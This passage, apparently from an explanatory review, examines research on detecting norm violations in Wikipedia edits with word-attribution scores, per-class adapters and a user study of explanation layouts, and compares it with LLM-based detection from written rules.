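They call this total a global relevance score, but point out that it only summarizes explanations for single edits. A global explanation would describe how the model works in general, including on edits it has not seen. The total also depends on how common a word is. A word that scores 0.1 in each of 30 edits gets 3.0 and ranks above a word that scores 0.9 in each of three edits and gets 2.7. The researchers' charts therefore also show each word's frequency.

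DistilBERT and RoBERTa differed on six of their top 20 words for swearing, and on six for hate speech as a whole. In one example edit, "man" counted towards swearing for RoBERTa but made no difference for DistilBERT. The models differ partly because they split words differently. DistilBERT breaks "nerd" into "ne" and "rd", while RoBERTa keeps it whole. Two communities with the same edits and the same norm could therefore give a member different reasons for a block if they had chosen different models.

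Some of the top words for swearing, such as "307" and "s", made no sense to the researchers. They see it as an advantage that the method reveals such words, because members can then tell that the model may be following faulty logic and retrain it with more examples. That is a sensible use of the scores, but an odd word is only a reason to look further, since Sundararajan and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell a model's mistakes from those of the scoring method. One could remove "307" from the edits and see whether the model's decisions change.

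For hate speech as a whole, the word "gay" has DistilBERT's highest total. This may be a problem because the word is often an insult in these edits but an ordinary word in many Wikipedia articles. The totals cover only hate-speech edits, so they cannot show whether the model also flags harmless uses. The model's recall on acceptable edits is high overall, but the researchers do not report it separately for edits that contain this word. A community would want that figure before letting the model block edits.

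The only evidence that such scores can change with a norm comes from the feature data, for which the thesis uses a different method, LIME. It makes 1,024 variations of an edit's features and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. With batch learning, a next comment about vandalism counted towards a violation before the simulated change and against one afterwards. This matches the relabelling, in which nearly all the newly accepted edits had such a comment. With online learning, most features had similarly low scores, and Freitas dos Santos notes that a member might have to change many things about an edit to make it acceptable.

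## New classes of violation, a study with users, and the reception

The group acknowledged two gaps in its 2023 article. A community could not add a violation class to the text model once it was built, and no real community members had tried the system. The group addressed the first in work presented at a conference in August 2023 and the second in a study with 114 people.

### One adapter for each class

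*Cross-community Adapter Learning (CAL) to Understand the Evolving Meanings of Norm Violation*, written with Stephen Cranefield and Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu of the University of Otago in New Zealand, replaces the single model and its six outputs with a set of adapters. An adapter is a small trainable network inserted into a language model whose own weights stay fixed. It usually has about 3% as many weights as the full model. If h is the list of numbers that represents a word at some layer, a typical adapter computes

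h + W₂ × ReLU(W₁ × h).

W₁ shrinks the list to a sixteenth of its length (from 768 numbers to 48 in DistilBERT), ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and W₂ restores the original length. Training changes W₁ and W₂ but not the language model.

Each class has its own adapter, which answers a single yes-or-no question, such as whether an edit is misogynistic. When members name a new class, the framework creates another adapter, and the existing ones stay as they are. For each class, it then trains as follows:

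1. It takes the edits in the class and an equal number of other violations.
2. If these do not fill a block of 256, it adds altered copies, made by swapping in synonyms or deleting random words.
3. It loads the adapter for the class, or creates one, and trains it on the block for 12 passes.
4. It calculates word scores with integrated gradients.

Deleting a word from an edit can remove the insult, so members have to check the altered copies. Half of a block should belong to the class. For racist edits, that means 128, but the Wikipedia collection has only 32, and about 26 of those are available for training at a time, so members would have to check about 100 altered copies. If the class already has an adapter, the framework alters only edits that the adapter detected in the previous round. It makes no copies of the violations that the adapter missed, so much of the extra training uses violations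 that the adapter can already detect.

The framework doesn't discover new classes of violation. Community members must notice that a new kind of insult is spreading and label some examples. The experiment didn't include a class that appeared partway through. All six were known from the start, and one of the authors stood in for the community.

### Borrowing examples from other communities

A new class starts with few examples, so the researchers first trained each adapter on data from other sources. The examples of swearing came from programmers' Slack chats (349 examples), and those of insults and sexual harassment came from abusive messages that people sent to chatbots (273 and 456). For racism, misogyny and attacks on LGBTQIA+ people, the researchers used 512 examples each from a dataset of hate speech that people and machine-learning models had generated together. They then trained the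 adapters on Wikipedia edits and compared them with adapters trained only on Wikipedia edits.

The table shows the recall that they report. The p-values compare the last two methods.

| Class | Outside data only | Wikipedia only | Outside data, then Wikipedia | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism | 0.853 | 0.768 | 0.976 | 0.0020 |
| Misogyny | 0.708 | 0.509 | 0.754 | 0.0020 |
| Attacks on LGBTQIA+ people | 0.597 | 0.854 | 0.934 | 0.0020 |
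| Insults and ableism | 0.668 | 0.764 | 0.848 | 0.0059 |
| Swearing | 0.507 | 0.870 | 0.895 | 0.0645 |
| Sexual harassment | 0.756 | 0.901 | 0.915 | 0.0525 |

Outside data helped most with racism and misogyny, the two classes with the fewest Wikipedia edits, and made little difference to sexual harassment, which has the most. The test compared ten pairs of results and gave a p-value of 0.0020, the lowest possible with ten pairs, which means that the adapters with outside data did better in all ten. Because the ten runs reuse the same edits, they are weaker evidence than ten separate experiments would be.

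The paper's precision, recall and F1 scores make sense if each is an average of two values, one for the edits in the class and one for all the other edits. These recalls are probably not the share of each class that the adapters found, because F1, which combines precision and recall, always lies between the two for a single class. For swearing with outside data only, the paper gives a precision of 0.509, a recall of 0.507 and an F1 score of 0.347. If the scores are averages, an adapter that never flagged anything would have a recall of (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5, and the 0.509 for misogyny would be almost as bad.

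On this reading, one can work back from the reported recall and precision to rough counts:

- **Misogyny:** the adapter trained only on Wikipedia found about 1 of the 56 edits, and the adapter with outside data found about 29.
- **Racism:** the numbers are about 17 and 31 of the 32 edits. The adapter with outside data also wrongly labelled about 16 other edits as racist, compared with about 6 for the adapter without it.

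Outside data thus seems to have helped even more than the printed recalls suggest, though it also led to more false positives for racism. The misogyny result shows that a community's adapter might detect almost no violations of a newly defined class if the community has no outside data to borrow.

Trained only on borrowed data, the swearing adapter did no better than guessing on Wikipedia edits. The researchers used the word scores to find out why. The programmers' data counted some sexual and anti-gay remarks as swearing, so the adapter gave words from those remarks high scores and mislabelled Wikipedia edits that contained them. After training on Wikipedia, those words had less influence. In the racism adapter, ordinary swear words lost influence, while slurs and the names of religious groups gained it. As with the word "gay" in the earlier model, the test could not show whether the adapter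 also flags harmless uses of those names.

Of the experiments with text, this one comes closest to testing a change in the norm, because the adapters learned one community's labels and then another's, though it doesn't test a change within a single community.

### A study of three ways to show an explanation

*Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?* (Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer, 2024) examines whether seeing the word scores changes how people judge a sentence. It compares a layout that shades the words of the sentence itself, one that lists the words with the highest total scores for the class, and one that does both.

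The researchers recruited 114 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned 38 to each layout. Everyone saw the same 20 sentences, ten for misogyny and ten for racism. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that each sentence belonged to the class, first without the explanation and then with it. This produced 4,560 ratings.

To analyse them, the researchers used a generalized additive model, which treats a rating as a sum of separate influences:

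rating = constant + layout + gender and ethnicity + participant + sentence.

The last two terms allow for some people rating everything more severely and some sentences being worse than others. Both had a clear effect, but the layouts did not. Compared with no explanation, the estimated effects were −0.22 for the shaded sentence (p = 0.72), −0.02 for the list (p = 0.98) and −0.02 for the combination (p = 0.98). The layouts also didn't differ significantly from one another, and neither gender nor ethnicity had a significant effect.

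This is weak evidence that explanations have no effect. The researchers chose groups of 38 to have a 95% chance of detecting a large difference, 0.84 standard deviations. In a simple comparison of two groups that size, the chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would be slightly below 60%.

The comparison with bare sentences may also have been less sensitive than necessary. The estimate for the shaded sentence has a standard error of 0.63, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between about −1.5 and 1.0 on the model's scale, a wide range for 1,520 ratings. Judging from the published tables, the model seems to have treated the two versions of each sentence as unrelated. The tables give 38 reference degrees of freedom for sentences in this comparison, which fits 40 different sentences, but 19 in the comparison between layouts, which fits 20. If so, the analysis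 lost much of the advantage of having people rate the same sentence twice.

The sentences chosen for the study were unlikely to change participants' opinions. One participant wrote that the language made the answers very obvious, and another wrote that the scores mostly confirmed what they already thought. Explanations might matter more for borderline cases, such as a joke that some members find offensive.

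Freitas dos Santos and colleagues also see explanations as a way to help people notice and correct the model's errors. Some participants noticed errors. One found the highlighting "strangely unfocused", and another pointed out that the model had missed a racist remark about someone's appearance. But only four of the 114 comments concerned the model's accuracy. The researchers did not ask anyone to correct a label, and they had no comparison group that looked for errors without explanations. Explanations plausibly help people give better feedback, but this remains a hypothesis.

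The study therefore left most of the feedback loop untested. The participants did not belong to the community whose norm they were judging, and none of their own edits had been blocked. Their ratings did not go back into the model, so the study could not show whether members' corrections would improve it.

Some evidence also suggests that explanations can help people get around a detector. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues discuss an experiment by Arora and others in which participants edited hotel reviews to lower a model's confidence that they were fake or genuine. Explanations of single reviews did not help participants predict the model's decisions, but an overview of the words it generally relied on helped them lower its confidence. The list layout gives members a similar overview, so a community might prefer to show it to moderators and give the person whose edit was blocked only the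 shaded sentence.

### Little response from outside the group

Most of the work that builds on the 2023 article is by the same researchers: the adapter framework, the user study, the journal article on feature data and the doctoral thesis in which Freitas dos Santos brings the research together. No one else appears to have replicated the experiments, published a substantial critique or used the system in a live community. Nobody therefore seems to have independently checked the odd results, such as the adapters' recall figures.

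Even close colleagues have taken other approaches. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield, 2026), which shares two authors with the adapter paper, presents a system that detects offensive comments on programmers' forums, highlights the offending words and suggests a more polite wording. It cites neither the adapter paper nor the 2023 article.

Their system avoids some of the problems of the Wikipedia experiments. It trains on comments that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had removed after moderation, so the labels come from the site's own enforcement rather than from hired workers. It also suggests a rewording while someone is writing, which keeps the criticism but removes the insult. This gives a well-meaning member an alternative to being blocked. Thirty people tried the system and mostly found it useful and easy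 to use, although rephrasing a comment took 4.6 seconds on average.

However, Cheriyan and colleagues trained their models on comments from 2020 or earlier and do not update them with users' reactions. Theirs is the kind of fixed classifier that the 2023 article set out to replace.

### Judging from written rules

Other researchers have tried to reduce the need for labelled examples by describing the task to a language model. He, May and Lerman (2024) took an early step with *CPL-NoViD*, a method that puts the context of a comment into a natural-language prompt. It did well across communities and types of rule, and could adapt from a few examples.

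In *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (2024), He, Ranathunga and colleagues went further and used no examples. They gave three language models ten household rules, such as keeping fruit in the refrigerator, and 80 computer-generated stories about a family. The models had to decide which rules the family had broken. Cranefield and Savarimuthu are again co-authors, and this paper, which appeared in a conference volume in 2025, does not cite Freitas dos Santos either.

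GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human judges in 86% of cases, Mixtral in 81% and Llama 2 in 58%. GPT-4 missed 51% of the violations and wrongly reported a violation in 4% of the other cases. These figures imply that only about a fifth of the cases were violations, so a program that always answered "no violation" would have been right about 80% of the time, which makes the 86% less impressive. Some of the misses were abstentions, because the researchers counted "cannot be determined" as "no". A community could send such cases to a person.

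All three models are long outdated, and current ones would probably do much better. The approach also has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on exact accuracy, which is that people can change a rule by editing it. If the family decides that tomatoes may stay on the counter, someone can edit the rule, and the model can apply the new version to the next story. The methods of Freitas dos Santos and colleagues would need new labels and more training, and with text they might need dozens of examples.

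Written rules help a system keep up with a changing norm only if someone updates them. In the example of the slur that becomes a friendly greeting, members may start to accept some uses long before they agree on how to reword the rule. A system that learns from their labels could detect the change earlier. The models in the household study do not learn from feedback, and no one has compared the two approaches on the same data.

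They could also be combined. He and colleagues suggest retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant material and adds it to the prompt. A community could store members' recent corrections and show the model the most similar ones with each new edit. But the community would have to keep past actions, which Freitas dos Santos and colleagues wanted to avoid.

*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites the household study as a promising way to detect violations but argues that detection is not enough, because people sometimes break a rule on purpose and for good reasons. The paper does not mention the work of Freitas dos Santos, but its argument applies to it. One of its examples is a social network that bans images of female nipples. Activists post pictures of breastfeeding anyway and accept being banned, hoping to change the rule.

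Slavkovik and colleagues propose, but have not built or tested, a procedure that would punish such a post and also record it as a reason to review the rule. Trolls, who break rules for show, would have no say in that review. The feedback loop in the 2023 article would count the activists' posts as further examples of violations unless members relabelled them, and it has no step for checking whether an objection comes from a reformer or a troll.
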